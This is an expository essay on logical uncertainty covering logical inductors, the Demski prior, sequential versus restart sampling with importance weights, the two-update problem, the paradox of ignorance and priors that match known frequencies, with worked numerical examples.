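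A trader can also profit from sentences that the axioms never settle. Suppose it buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. If the deductive process then proves "A or B", the shares must be worth at least $10, even if nobody can prove either sentence alone.

A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. Many useful properties follow from this condition because a market that lacked them would offer some trader unlimited profits. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must converge. This holds for any order in which a computable deductive process releases its theorems, so a troll of the kind Demski described cannot keep a probability moving back and forth forever. Similar arguments show that the limiting prices are coherent.

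Other traders push up the prices of theorems before their proofs are found. Suppose a program can quickly list theorems with longer and longer proofs. If their prices kept falling below 99 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect a dollar and buy another. The price of the nth theorem on day n must therefore approach a dollar, even if the proof appears much later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market with the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough earlier ones.

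The market's prices also come to reflect relations among sentences that are not yet settled. If exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, but it is hard to tell which three, the sum of the seven prices approaches $3 and stays close to it in the long run, even if new evidence moves individual prices. Logical inductors therefore satisfy inductive coherence and many stronger conditions of the same type.

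### How the algorithm sets the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also construct an algorithm that produces such prices. On day n it carries out these steps:

1. Add trader number n to a list that will eventually include every efficiently computable trader.
2. Give each trader on the list copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Scale down any trade that could make a copy lose more than its budget under a truth assignment that is still possible.
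3. Combine all the copies into one large trader, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^−(k+b).
4. Search for prices at which the large trader's orders for the day could gain at most 2^−n dollars, whichever sentences are true.

The weights limit the large trader's total loss to $2. If any trader on the list exploited the market, some budgeted copy of it would too, and so would the large trader, because a small fixed share of unlimited winnings is still unlimited. But the large trader can gain no more than 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2 and so on, which adds up to less than a dollar. So no trader on the list can exploit the market.

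The search in step 4 in effect raises the price of anything the large trader wants to buy and lowers the price of anything it wants to sell. Suppose the large trader has two active members. When A costs p dollars, one orders 3(0.3 − p) shares and the other orders 0.5 − p shares, where a negative order is a sale. Their combined order is 1.4 − 4p, which is zero at a price of 35 cents. The first member's orders respond more strongly to the price, so the result is closer to 30 cents than to 50. Traders that have made money can also place larger orders than those that have lost it, so they have more influence on later prices.

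With many sentences, the orders for each one may depend on the prices of all the others. Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed point theorem to show that there are still prices at which the trader's only orders, if any, are to buy at exactly $1 or sell at exactly $0, and it cannot gain by either. The algorithm only needs prices close enough to these to keep the possible gain within 2^−n dollars, so it can search through ordinary fractions.

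Brouwer's theorem applies only if orders change continuously with prices, so the definition of a trader requires this. The sentence "this sentence costs less than 50 cents today" refers to its own price. A trader that bought a share at any price below 50 cents and sold one at 50 cents or more would place an order at every price. If a trader's orders change continuously, and it buys at some prices and sells at others, there must be a price in between at which it places no order.

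### Calibration and unpredictable sequences

The calibration theorem in *Logical Induction* applies to any sequence of sentences that a program can list quickly and each of which the axioms settle. Suppose a logical inductor gives infinitely many of these sentences a probability between 79% and 81% on their own day (day n for the nth sentence). If the share of those sentences that are true approaches a limit, the limit must be between 79% and 81%. If the share never settles, it must still come arbitrarily close to that range infinitely often. The exact theorem gives sentences with probabilities near the edges of the range only partial weight, so that the weight varies continuously with the probability.

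Even a good reasoner can look badly calibrated if the share of true sentences never settles. Suppose the sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a remote digit of π determines whether the sentences in a cluster are all true or all false. Someone who cannot predict the digit should give each sentence a probability of 50%. But the latest cluster always makes up about 90% of the sentences so far, so at the end of each cluster the overall share of true sentences is either about 90% or more, or about 10% or less.

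A reasoner can also be perfectly calibrated while ignoring obvious differences between sentences. If half of the sentences are obviously true and 60% of the rest are true, a reasoner who gives every sentence 80% is perfectly calibrated, even though it could do much better. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result about bias. It applies to any weighting rule that a program can write down quickly, provided the weights add up to infinity. The rule may depend continuously on the prices so far. Under any such rule, the weighted average of each sentence's price minus its true value (1 or 0) comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, so if the average has a limit, the limit is 0. In the example, a rule that selected only the obvious sentences would find them priced 0.2 too low. A logical inductor cannot keep making this mistake if a quick program can recognise the obvious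 cases.

The rule gives the market good feedback if it selects sentences far enough apart for an efficient program to find out whether each one was true before the market has to price the next. With good feedback, the average error must go to 0, even if the share of selected sentences that are true never settles.

The theorem on pseudorandom sequences is the counterpart of the generalised Benford test. A sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if the share of true sentences approaches p under every weighting rule of this kind. The price of the nth sentence on day n then also approaches p. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of sentences saying that certain digits of π are 7, with positions that grow too fast for the market to compute the digits in time. If these digits are as hard to predict as they seem, the price approaches 10 cents. Under a similar assumption, the prices of the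 Benford sentences approach 30.1 cents.

This is again because a trader could profit from any other price. If the market kept pricing Benford sentences at 25 cents, a trader could buy shares that pay 30.1 cents on average. To limit its possible losses, it would have to wait for earlier bets to pay off before buying more, but its winnings would still grow without bound.

A more general version lets the frequency vary from one sentence to the next and considers only rules that leave enough time between the sentences they select. It therefore covers the clusters, which get prices near 50 cents. It also shows that if 25% of a class of questions have been true, their prices approach 25 cents as long as nothing the market can quickly compute divides the class into parts with different frequencies. But if 40% of the odd-numbered questions and 10% of the even-numbered ones are true, and both parts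 are otherwise unpredictable, the prices approach 40 cents and 10 cents.

### Conditioning on a new sentence

Garrabrant and colleagues calculate the probability of A given B by the usual formula, dividing the price of "A and B" by the price of B, but they cap the result at 1 because early prices can be incoherent. Before prices reflect the rule that "A and B" can't be more probable than B, "A and B" might cost 12 cents and B 1 cent. Without the cap, the probability of A given B would then be 1,200%.

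Conditioning a logical inductor on B in this way provably gives a logical inductor for the theory with B as an additional axiom. The new inductor therefore has all the properties described so far, including calibration and the ability to learn frequencies. The reasoner can also condition on an endless list of new sentences, if a program can list them quickly, by using the first sentence on day 1, the first two on day 2 and so on. One could thus start with an inductor that has only the rules of logic and turn it into one for Peano arithmetic by conditioning on the axioms.

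This would not work with the Solomonoff prior, but a logical inductor's limiting prices give a positive probability to all the axioms together, as long as the axioms are consistent.

We can see why the price of a single sentence cannot go to zero, if the axioms do not refute it, by imagining a trader who starts with a dollar. The trader spends 50 cents on one share when the price falls to 50 cents, 25 cents on another when the price falls to 25 cents, and so on, never spending more than a dollar in total. If the price went to zero, the trader would end up with unlimited shares, each of which might still pay a dollar.

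A minimum probability protects general laws, which lost nearly all their probability under independent coin flips. The minimum for a sentence depends on the length of the shortest program that prints it, as in the modified Demski prior. A logical inductor still may never become certain of a true law, however many instances it sees. Garrabrant and colleagues accept this as unavoidable for a method that is computable and becomes coherent in the limit.

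### What the guarantees leave out

All these theorems describe what happens eventually. They are compatible with any prices on a finite number of days. For example, if we take a logical inductor and set every price on day 23 to zero, the result is still a logical inductor.

No program can compute how long the wait will be, either. Suppose one could take any sentence and any threshold below a dollar, such as 99 or 99.9 cents, and name a day after which the price would be above that threshold if the sentence was a theorem. We could then find out whether any given sentence A was a theorem by running two searches side by side, one for a proof of A and one for a threshold that the price of A failed to exceed after the named day. One of the searches would have to succeed, because the price of a sentence that is not a theorem converges to something below a dollar. But no program can decide in general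 whether a sentence of arithmetic is a theorem.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use. With only ten sentences and prices in whole cents, there are about 10^20 possible price lists, and the algorithm has to check each one it tries against up to 1,024 combinations of truth values. The real search covers more sentences and finer prices over time. Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend the algorithm for practical use and compare it with Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which cannot be computed but has inspired practical methods. Their framework would also work with a smaller class of traders, such as those that run in linear time. The prices would then take less time to compute but would reflect fewer patterns. In 2016 they left open how the running time trades off against the speed of convergence.

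Someone who cares about one conjecture cannot direct the algorithm to focus on it. The algorithm also provides limited help with Garber's problem of old evidence. It gets better at finding patterns in theorems it has already seen, but it finds them by working through every possible trader, which does little to explain how a scientist comes up with a new theory.

The day-23 example also shows that a logical inductor's daily changes of belief need not be Bayesian updates. Every price falls to zero that day and recovers the next, and conditioning can never raise a probability from zero. The algorithm's own changes are less arbitrary, but it still finds each day's prices by a new search instead of conditioning the previous day's prices on the new theorems. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) call this mechanism "not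 very transparent" and hope for a more principled account of how a single inference should change a probability.

Logical inductors learn to trust their later prices, which is the requirement that Demski separated from conditioning. For the nth sentence in a quickly listed sequence, the gap between its price on day n and the market's expectation that day of its price on a later day, such as day 2n, shrinks to zero as n grows. Similarly, the market learns to give the sentence a probability of at least about 95%, conditional on its later price being above 95 cents. Both results hold only in the limit, so on any particular day a bettor might still profit from a change of belief that conditioning would not have produced.

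## Whether adding an axiom and updating on it give the same probability

A reasoner can add a new fact to its axioms before it draws any truth values, or condition on the fact afterwards. Restart sampling gives the same probability both ways, because it discards the same combinations of truth values. A sampler that builds a theory one sentence at a time can give different probabilities. Three sentences, a, b and c, are enough to show this. Let q be the sentence "exactly one of a, b and c is true".

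### Where q comes in the order

Conditioning three fair coins on q gave a, b and c probability 1/3 each, whereas accepting q first and then settling a, b and c in turn gave 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The second result looks like a simple mistake in conditioning, because the sampler used the original probability of a, 1/2, instead of its probability given q, 1/3.

But correct conditioning can produce the same numbers. Suppose the sampler draws q like any other sentence, immediately after a. Either value of q is consistent with either value of a, so the sampler flips a fair coin for q too. With probability 1/4, a and q are both true, and b and c must then be false. Also with probability 1/4, a is false and q is true, and another coin flip decides which of b and c is true. The probability of a given q is therefore 1/2.

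| Order of settling | Probability of q | a, b and c after conditioning on q |
|---|---|---|
| q, a, b, c | 1/2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| a, q, b, c | 1/2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| a, b, q, c | 3/8 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| a, b, c, q | 3/8 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

In the last two orders, a and b both come up true in a quarter of the samples before the sampler reaches q, which rules out q in those samples. In the first two, the sampler settles q too early for that to happen.

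The order matters for the Demski prior because short sentences tend to come up first. If a and q are short while b and c are long, most samples will settle a and q early, and the probability of a given q will be close to 1/2.

If the order is uniformly random, each sentence's average probability is (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4)/3 = 1/3, which matches the restart answer. This works only because q is symmetric in the three sentences, and a random order did not give the restart answer for the pair in which A implies B.

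### Weighting each sample

A correction that works for any order follows from comparing how often the two methods produce the same result. Suppose the sampler settles sentences 1 to n in order, redrawing the value of each sentence until it fits what the sampler has kept so far. Let Z_i be the chance that a fresh draw at step i fits, and let p_i be the chance of drawing one particular value that does. Redrawing raises the chance of that value to p_i/Z_i. A whole path, meaning one complete series of values, therefore comes up with probability

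(p_1 · p_2 · … · p_n) / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_n).

One attempt at restart sampling produces the same path with probability p_1 · p_2 · … · p_n, and the surviving paths keep those proportions. So the sequential sampler produces too many paths with a small product of Zs, those where early choices left little freedom later. Multiplying each sample's weight by Z_i at every step cancels the excess.

The weights for the order a, b, c, with q as an axiom, are as follows.

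| True sentence | Probability of the path | Z_1, Z_2, Z_3 | Weight | Probability × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| b | 1/4 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| c | 1/4 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 |

All three paths count equally after weighting, so each sentence gets 1/3. The last column adds up to 3/8, which is the chance that three coin flips satisfy q. The average weight of the samples therefore also estimates how often a restart sampler would succeed.

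With fair coins, the sampler can find Z_i by checking both truth values of the sentence. Z_i is 1 if both fit, 1/2 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. A dead end, which could trap Demski's algorithm in its inner loop, then gives the sample a weight of 0, so the sampler can drop that sample without biasing the others.

### Running many samples side by side

Statisticians call this technique importance sampling. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön, 2019) explains that one draws from a convenient distribution and weights each draw by its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the convenient one. When a draw is built step by step, its weight is multiplied by one new factor at each step.

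The difficulty is that the weights become very unequal. The variance of the estimates generally grows exponentially with the number of steps, until a single sample carries nearly all the weight. In a five-sample demonstration by Naesseth and colleagues, this happened within six steps.

In the example of 100 unrelated pairs, where A implies B in each pair, a sampler that settles A before B halves the weight whenever A comes out true. A is true in about 50 pairs in a typical sequential sample, but in only about 33 in a typical restart survivor. Fewer than 1 in 2,000 sequential samples have 33 or fewer pairs with A true, and those samples carry about half of the total weight. Roughly 38,000 weighted samples therefore give as much information as one restart survivor, which is still far fewer than the three trillion attempts that restart sampling needs to produce one.

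Sequential Monte Carlo improves on this by resampling. It runs many samples side by side and, after each step, draws a new population from them in proportion to their weights, allowing repeats. Samples with low weights tend to disappear, and those with high weights tend to appear several times. It then makes all the weights equal again.

Suppose 1,200 samples settle a, b and c with q as an axiom.

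1. After the coin for a, about 600 samples have a true and 600 have it false.
2. Where a is true, b must be false, so those samples get a weight of 1/2. The others keep a weight of 1, and about half of them have b true. Resampling leaves about 400 samples with a true, 400 with b true and 400 with neither.
3. Only one value of c fits in each sample, so all the weights halve together and the proportions stay the same.

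Each of the three sentences ends up true in about 400 samples. The average weights at the three steps are 1, 3/4 and 1/2, and their product is again 3/8. With the 100 pairs, using a thousand samples and resampling after every pair would typically estimate the success rate of restart sampling, 3 in 10^13, to within about 10%.

Repeated copying during resampling leaves many of the final samples with the same ancestors, so an estimate for a sentence settled early is based on fewer independent draws than there are samples in the population.

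*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) describes the same distortion in language models made to obey a constraint one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If a drawn token fits the constraint with probability Z, redrawing until one fits takes 1/Z draws on average. The paper's adaptive version never draws a rejected token twice and typically needs orders of magnitude fewer checks than testing every token in the vocabulary.

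### Weights in an infinite language

Both restart sampling and its weighted substitute need a finite list of sentences. In an infinite language, the sampler keeps reaching sentences that its theory already proves or refutes. For each of these, only one truth value is consistent with the theory, so Z_i is 1/2, and twenty such sentences bring the weight below one in a million. Because there are infinitely many of them, the weight of every path and the success rate of restart sampling both go to zero. *Is logic epistemically appropriate?*, a forum essay, gives the general result that under any computable distribution, the logically consistent outcomes have a total probability of zero.

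A theorem halves the weight of every sample, which does no harm because only the proportions matter. But sentences that halve only some of the weights change those proportions. For example, if the sampler has settled A before it reaches "A or D", only one value of "A or D" fits when A is true, but both fit when A is false. The weighted probability of A can therefore go up and down forever, as it did when S grew under restart sampling.

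Without weights, A keeps the probability of 1/2 that it got at the first step, whatever sentences come later. This is why the unweighted sampler converges, and also why it can disagree with conditioning. We can't just add the weights to the Demski prior and keep its guarantee of convergence.

### The two-update problem

Demski noticed the disagreement in his own prior, and then in every other proposal that he and Garrabrant came up with. In *the two update problem part 1*, he writes P_T for the distribution built on a set of axioms T, and P_∅ for the one built without axioms. For any sentence φ, one might expect that

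P_T(φ) = P_∅(φ | T).

If the sampler settles a, b, c and q in that order, adding q as an axiom and conditioning on q give different probabilities for a. Adding q as an axiom gives 1/2, and conditioning on it gives 1/3.

A random order hides the problem in the previous example but not in others. Suppose the sampler draws A, B, "A implies B" and their negations equally often. If the implication is an axiom, A has probability 3/8, or 37.5%. If the sampler draws the implication like any other sentence and the reasoner then conditions on it, A has probability 11/32, or about 34.4%. The results differ because the implication comes after A or B in two-thirds of the possible orders, so whether it is true depends partly on what the sampler has already chosen.

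One could make the equation true by definition by building a distribution without axioms and conditioning it on T whenever P_T is needed, at least if T is finite. Demski thinks this misses the point, because the same disagreement appears without any change of axioms. A reasoner can only approximate its prior, and it improves the approximation whenever it finds a proof. In the proposals he considered, these improvements didn't look like Bayesian updates either.

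For example, suppose q is a theorem that the reasoner has not yet proved. A sampler that settles a, b and c in turn gives each of them 1/2. Once the reasoner finds the proof, the sampler's probabilities change to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, whereas conditioning its earlier distribution on q would have given 1/3 each. The reasoner proved q without adding an axiom, so redefining P_T doesn't help.

According to *the two update problem part 3*, the modified Demski prior, which samples programs instead of sentences, has the same problem because it also builds each theory by repeated draws. Drawing a single program avoids the repetition, but many programs will neither assert nor deny a given sentence X. The resulting probabilities resemble those of Dempster–Shafer theory, in which the support for a claim and its negation can add up to less than 1.

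The reasoner can still update on X in two ways. Suppose the outputs of 50% of the programs imply X, those of 20% imply "not X", and those of the remaining 30% leave X open. Only the outputs of this last group imply Y. If the reasoner conditions on a program's output implying X, it keeps only the 50%, and Y gets probability 0. If it removes only the programs that contradict X and adds X to the output of the rest, it keeps 80%, and Y gets probability 3/8.

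*the two update problem monotonicity* considers the weaker requirement that adding consequences of φ to the axioms should never lower the probability of φ. Sentence-by-sentence sampling meets it. If a series of draws produces a theory containing φ, every sentence the sampler kept is consistent with φ, and so with everything φ implies. The same draws therefore produce the same theory when some of those consequences are axioms from the start.

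This still allows large differences from conditioning. The statement "at least one of a, b and c is true" follows from a. Conditioning three fair coins on it raises the probability of a from 1/2 to 4/7, but a sampler that takes it as an axiom and settles a first still gives a probability 1/2.

Logical inductors only partly solve the problem. Conditioning one on a new sentence gives an inductor for the enlarged theory, but its probabilities need not match those of an inductor built directly from that theory.

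### The paradox of ignorance

The choice between the two updates can leave a better-informed reasoner worse off. Christiano described such a case in section 6.1.5 of his 2014 report *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics*. Two reasoners want to know whether every number has property Q. They use the same prior and the same axioms, but one has much more computing power. Both can consult a machine that tests any number for Q but takes longer for larger numbers. Every number does have Q, but the axioms don't prove it.

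The stronger reasoner has already proved many of the small cases and gives them probability 1, so it learns nothing when the machine confirms them. It must wait for larger cases, while the weaker reasoner can learn from the small ones right away.

For a numerical example, suppose a sampler settles the law G first and then the separate cases. If G comes out true, all the cases must be true. Otherwise, the sampler flips a coin for each. Suppose also that the machine takes one second to test the number 1, and each later number takes twice as long as the one before. The machine confirms the first ten cases in 17 minutes, and the weaker reasoner conditions on them, which raises the probability of G from 1/2 to 1,024/1,025, or 99.9%. The stronger reasoner has proved these ten cases and uses them as axioms, so its sampler still gives G a probability of 1/2. To reach 99.9%, it has to condition on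 the next ten cases, which take the machine another 12 days to test.

Demski notes that this falls well short of a formal proof that the problem is real, and that Christiano suggests several ways to avoid it. For example, proving a case might raise the probability of the law as much as seeing the machine confirm it. Demski warns that this is harder to arrange than it sounds. Weighting the samples doesn't achieve this, even though it makes the two reasoners in the example agree. Both end up at 1/2 after ten cases, because restart sampling from coin flips can hardly learn a law from examples.

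*Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values* begins with the claim that the stronger reasoner is right to be less confident in the law. The stronger reasoner knows other reasons why the small cases hold, so it needs the law less to explain them. Learning those reasons should make the weaker reasoner less confident too.

One commenter in the discussion accepts this if the reasons have something in common that applies only to small numbers. But if each case has its own unrelated reason, it becomes increasingly puzzling that they all turn out true, and the law should become more probable. Another commenter similarly argues that if nobody selected the cases to mislead, the reasoner shouldn't ignore them just because it computed them itself. Both replies seem right for the example, because the stronger reasoner has found nothing special about the numbers from 1 to 10.

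The discussion also considers whether the stronger reasoner simply has a different prior. Someone who knows two cases are true, but gives the law the same probability as before, must treat those cases as weaker evidence for the law than the other reasoner does. This describes the disagreement but doesn't show who is right.

The same commenter asks whether a more accurate prior can lead to less accurate beliefs after the same observations. It can, at least on a score that adds up the accuracy of the separate probabilities. Suppose both reasoners give the true law probability 1/2, but only the stronger one already knows that Q(1) and Q(2) are true, so it starts out more accurate. After both observe Q(1) and Q(2), the weaker one raises its probability for the law to 4/5, while the stronger one stays at 1/2 and is now less accurate.

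### Betting against a planned change of belief

A reasoner that plans to depart from conditioning can also lose money for certain. Suppose it has flipped fair coins for a, b and c. It gives q a probability of 3/8, and a given q a probability of 1/3. But it plans to use q as an axiom if it learns that q is true, which will put a at 1/2. A bookmaker who knows the plan can propose three trades, each of which the reasoner will consider fair at the time:

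1. Today, the bookmaker pays the reasoner $2 for a ticket worth $6 if a is true. They cancel the trade if q turns out to be false.
2. Today, the bookmaker also sells the reasoner, for 37.5 cents, a ticket worth $1 if q is true.
3. If the reasoner learns that q is true, the bookmaker sells it the $6 ticket back for $3.

If q is true, the bookmaker makes $1 on the $6 ticket and pays out $1 on the other one. If q is false, it does neither. Either way, the bookmaker keeps the 37.5 cents. Philosophers call a set of trades like this a diachronic Dutch book because it exploits a change of belief over time.

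The argument works without a real bookmaker. The reasoner now thinks that a ticket would be worth only $2 once it learns q, but it would then pay anyone up to $3 for it. *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* argues that a reasoner that can foresee such losses will modify itself to prevent them. The reasoner would then discard the methods that were supposed to make its probabilities coherent in the long run, because these methods don't update by conditioning.

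Conditioning on proofs would not necessarily make the reasoner better off, because it can expose the reasoner to trolls. The reasoner would still prefer to condition, since it considers a long run of misleading proofs almost impossible. The essay treats this as a reason not to trust the reasoner's own judgment, because we can see from outside that someone could easily produce such a run.

The essay also discusses whether reasoners should give up logic and use only models that a program can run to completion, though its author doesn't endorse this and doubts that it would solve the problem. A program might make predictions with a pool of models while it searches for better ones. It can shift weight among the models in its pool by conditioning, but adding a newly discovered model is a different kind of change, and the program may have an incentive to prevent that too.

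### Whether a proof is ordinary evidence

Perhaps a reasoner with limited time should not treat a proof as ordinary evidence. Demski's distinction between trusting one's later beliefs and conditioning on proofs supports this reply, because trusting one's later beliefs leads to conditioning on proofs only if the reasoner can foresee how it will react to them. The bookmaker's trades worked because the reasoner had announced a fixed rule. Suppose instead that the reasoner will give 1/2 to whichever of a, b and c its sampler settles first, and can't predict which that will be. Its expected later probability for a is then 1/3, the same as its present conditional probability. The bookmaker no longer has a predictable change to exploit, even though the reasoner never ends up at 1/3.

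*Superconditioning* (2024) represents such changes more generally, as conditioning in a finer probability space on propositions that the reasoner's own space may not contain. In the example, we can split the case in which only b is true into two equally likely halves, and do the same for c. If we then condition on the event made up of the whole case in which only a is true and one half of each of the other two, the three cases have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

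This doesn't justify always moving to those numbers on learning q. The finer proposition has probability 1/4, and q has probability 3/8. In a third of the cases where q is true, the finer proposition is false, and the probability of a should then be 0. A single change of belief can look like conditioning even if following the plan that produced it would lose money.

The betting argument also needs more assumptions in logic than elsewhere. If q is a theorem, "the reasoner learns q" has to mean something like "the reasoner proves q by Friday", which may not happen even though q is true. The reasoner therefore needs a probability for its own future proofs, and for a together with those proofs, before the bookmaker can offer the first two trades. A prior over mathematical sentences doesn't automatically give sensible values for these probabilities. The argument is strongest against a method with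 a known bias, such as always favouring the sentence it settles first, and much weaker against changes that nobody could have predicted without doing the calculation.

### Keeping conditioning and relaxing consistency

In his report, Christiano tries to keep updating correct by requiring less consistency at the start. According to the abstract, which MIRI published with its announcement, the report gives a tractable algorithm that assigns probabilities to sentences of first-order logic and updates them on observations. He also treats mathematical theories as hidden structure that constrains what we can observe, so the output of a machine like the one in the paradox of ignorance can be evidence about an abstract mathematical fact.

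The three sentences show how a reasoner could relax consistency and still update by conditioning. Suppose the reasoner accepts q but has time to compare a, b and c only two at a time. It finds that no two of them can both be true, but not that at least one must be. Four combinations remain, including the impossible one in which all three are false, and a, b and c each get probability 1/4. When a longer search rules out the impossible combination, ordinary conditioning raises each of them to 1/3.

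This requires the reasoner to keep a probability for every combination of truth values, which soon becomes impractical. Storing probabilities only for single sentences and pairs saves space but loses information that later updates need. Suppose a, b and c each have probability 1/2 and each pair is true together with probability 1/4. The three could be independent, or c could be true exactly when a and b have different truth values. If the reasoner then learns that a and b are both true, c still has probability 1/2 in the first case but has probability 0 in the second.

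Choosing the maximum entropy distribution settles the matter by making the coins independent. In general, this distribution gives each combination of truth values a probability proportional to a product of factors, one for each sentence and each pair. To turn these products into probabilities, the reasoner has to divide them by their sum over all combinations. The sum is easy to compute if the links between sentences form no loops, but in general it has about 10^30 terms for a hundred sentences. In practice the reasoner would have to approximate it, and later improving the approximation could again change the reasoner's probabilities in a way that conditioning doesn't describe.

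## Whether the probabilities match a known frequency

A reasoner sometimes knows what share of a group of statements is true without knowing which ones. Hahn describes such a case, which he credits to Christiano, in a note he wrote after the 2013 workshop. The reasoner considers 10^100 statements, φ(1), φ(2) and so on, all of which the axioms leave open, and learns that exactly 90% of them are true. It should then give each one a probability of about 0.9, but the Demski prior gives about 0.5 to the statements with short descriptions.

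The workshop participants had settled, roughly, on four requirements for a prior over a finite set S of sentences:

- A program can compute the prior from S, and can quickly approximate the result of conditioning on a new axiom.
- The probabilities approach a coherent limit as S grows.
- Every sentence that logic doesn't rule out keeps a minimum probability, which depends on its length.
- After conditioning on a claim such as "90% of φ(1) to φ(N) are true", the reasoner gives any particular φ(c) a probability of about 0.9, unless logic demands otherwise.

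Hahn considers the Demski prior the closest to satisfactory of the earlier proposals. It has the right kind of limit, gives every consistent sentence a minimum probability, and can be computed by a program, though probably not quickly. However, its probabilities don't match known frequencies. Restart sampling from fair coins has neither the limit nor the minimum, but it gives each φ(n) exactly 0.9 if all of them are in S.

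### Why short statements come out at 50%

Suppose the sampler accepts the 90% claim and then settles the statements one at a time. No axiom bears on φ(n), so the sampler in effect flips a fair coin for it, and about half of the early statements come out false. The claim allows only 10^99 false statements, and the sampler reaches this limit after about 2 × 10^99 flips. It must then make the remaining 8 × 10^99 statements true.

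This would do no harm if the sampler drew the statements in a uniformly random order. Each statement would have a 20% chance of being drawn before the quota ran out, when it is true half the time, and an 80% chance of being drawn afterwards, when it is always true. Its overall probability would then be 90%. But the sampler tends to draw short sentences first, so short statements get probabilities closer to 50% and long ones get probabilities closer to 100%.

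Suppose each extra digit in n makes φ(n) eleven times less likely to be drawn, as in Demski's grammar, and no other sentences interfere. Then φ(n) gets a probability of about 93% if n has a hundred digits, 60% if it has 99 and 50% if it has fewer. The average is still 90%, because exactly 90% of the statements are true in every sample, so the error shows up only when we look at the short statements separately.

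A large number can also have a short description. Hahn's example is the number formed by the last hundred digits of the integer part of π times a tower of four sevens (7^7^7^7). A sampler can draw the statement about this number early, so it too gets a probability of about 0.5, although nothing connects φ to sevens or to π. The known frequency suggests that ten of a hundred such statements are false, but the reasoner's probabilities give an expected number of about fifty, and a chance of only about 1.5 in 10^17 that ten or fewer are false.

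### Ten statements, nine of them true

The same thing happens with ten statements if the reasoner knows that exactly nine are true and settles them in a fixed order. Statement 1 gets a fair coin. If it is false, the other nine must be true. If it is true, statement 2 gets a fair coin, so statement 2 is false with probability 1/4. Continuing in this way gives the ten statements probabilities of

0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.938, 0.969, 0.984, 0.992, 0.996, 0.998 and 0.998.

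Restart sampling, which keeps 10 draws in 1,024, gives each statement 0.9.

We can score both sets of probabilities by their mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between each statement's probability and its truth value (1 or 0).

| False statement | Error, settling in order | Error, restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 0.033 | 0.090 |
| Statement 2 | 0.083 | 0.090 |
| Statement 3 | 0.108 | 0.090 |
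| Statement 10 | 0.133 | 0.090 |
| Average over all ten | 0.113 | 0.090 |

Settling in order does better than restarting if statement 1 or 2 is the false one, and worse in the other eight cases. If the false one is equally likely to be any of the ten, the expected error is about 0.113 for settling in order and 0.090 for restarting. To prefer settling in order, one would need a reason to suspect the early statements more than the others. For example, if statements 2 to 10 are equally likely to be the false one, the chance that it is statement 1 would have to be above about 36%.

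### Whether the note conditions correctly

A commenter in the workshop's online discussion objected that the note conditions incorrectly. Before the reasoner learns the frequency, all combinations of truth values for the φ statements are equally likely, by symmetry. Those that fit the 90% claim stay equally likely after conditioning, so every φ(n) should get 0.9. The note's calculation instead assumes the claim from the start and keeps flipping the original coins.

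The note's author admitted that he had written it in a hurry and might have made an error, but he replied that correct conditioning can also fail. The frequency claim is itself a sentence, so the sampler may draw it before settling most of the statements. He illustrated this with the three-sentence example in which the sampler draws a and "exactly one is true" early.

The ten statements show how much the timing matters. Let F be the claim that exactly nine of them are true. Suppose the sampler settles the statements in order, draws F at some point along the way, and flips a fair coin for F unless the earlier values already determine it. The reasoner then conditions on F.

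| Statements settled before F | Probability of F | Statement 1 after conditioning on F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.156 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.0098 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.0098 | 0.9 |

If F comes after four statements, for instance, it can be true only if all four are true or exactly one is false. Those five combinations are equally likely, and statement 1 is true in four of them.

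Samples with an early F also get more weight, because F is much more likely to be true in them. If F is equally likely to appear at any of the eleven possible points, conditioning on F gives statement 1 a probability of only about 0.62.

If F is drawn early, it has about an even chance of being true. If F is drawn last, it is true only if 10^100 fair coins, one per statement, land exactly 90% heads, and the odds against that have more than 10^99 digits. The Demski prior gives F a small but reasonable chance of being drawn first, so among samples that rely on coin flips, F was settled early in nearly all those where it is true. The commenter's calculation is therefore correct for a sampler that draws only the φ statements and their negations, but not for the Demski prior, which also draws F.

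### Whether short statements deserve different treatment

Demski was not convinced that his prior has a problem, because a sample can satisfy the 90% claim without coin flips. The sampler may instead draw a simple law such as "φ(n) is true exactly when n is not divisible by 10", which makes exactly 90% of the statements true. Conditioning on the frequency rules out most competing theories but not such laws. He expected the laws to be much more probable than theories that assign truth values at random to the simple cases until the quota runs out.

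This changes the probabilities but doesn't make them equal. Suppose that, after conditioning, the law about multiples of 10 is four times as probable as all the coin-flip theories together. Then φ(7) gets 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, but φ(10) gets 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Other laws would help narrow this gap. If the sampler gave equal weight to ten laws, each making φ(n) false for one last digit of n, those laws together would give every statement 0.9. But some of the ten are easier to state, and the prior gives those more weight.

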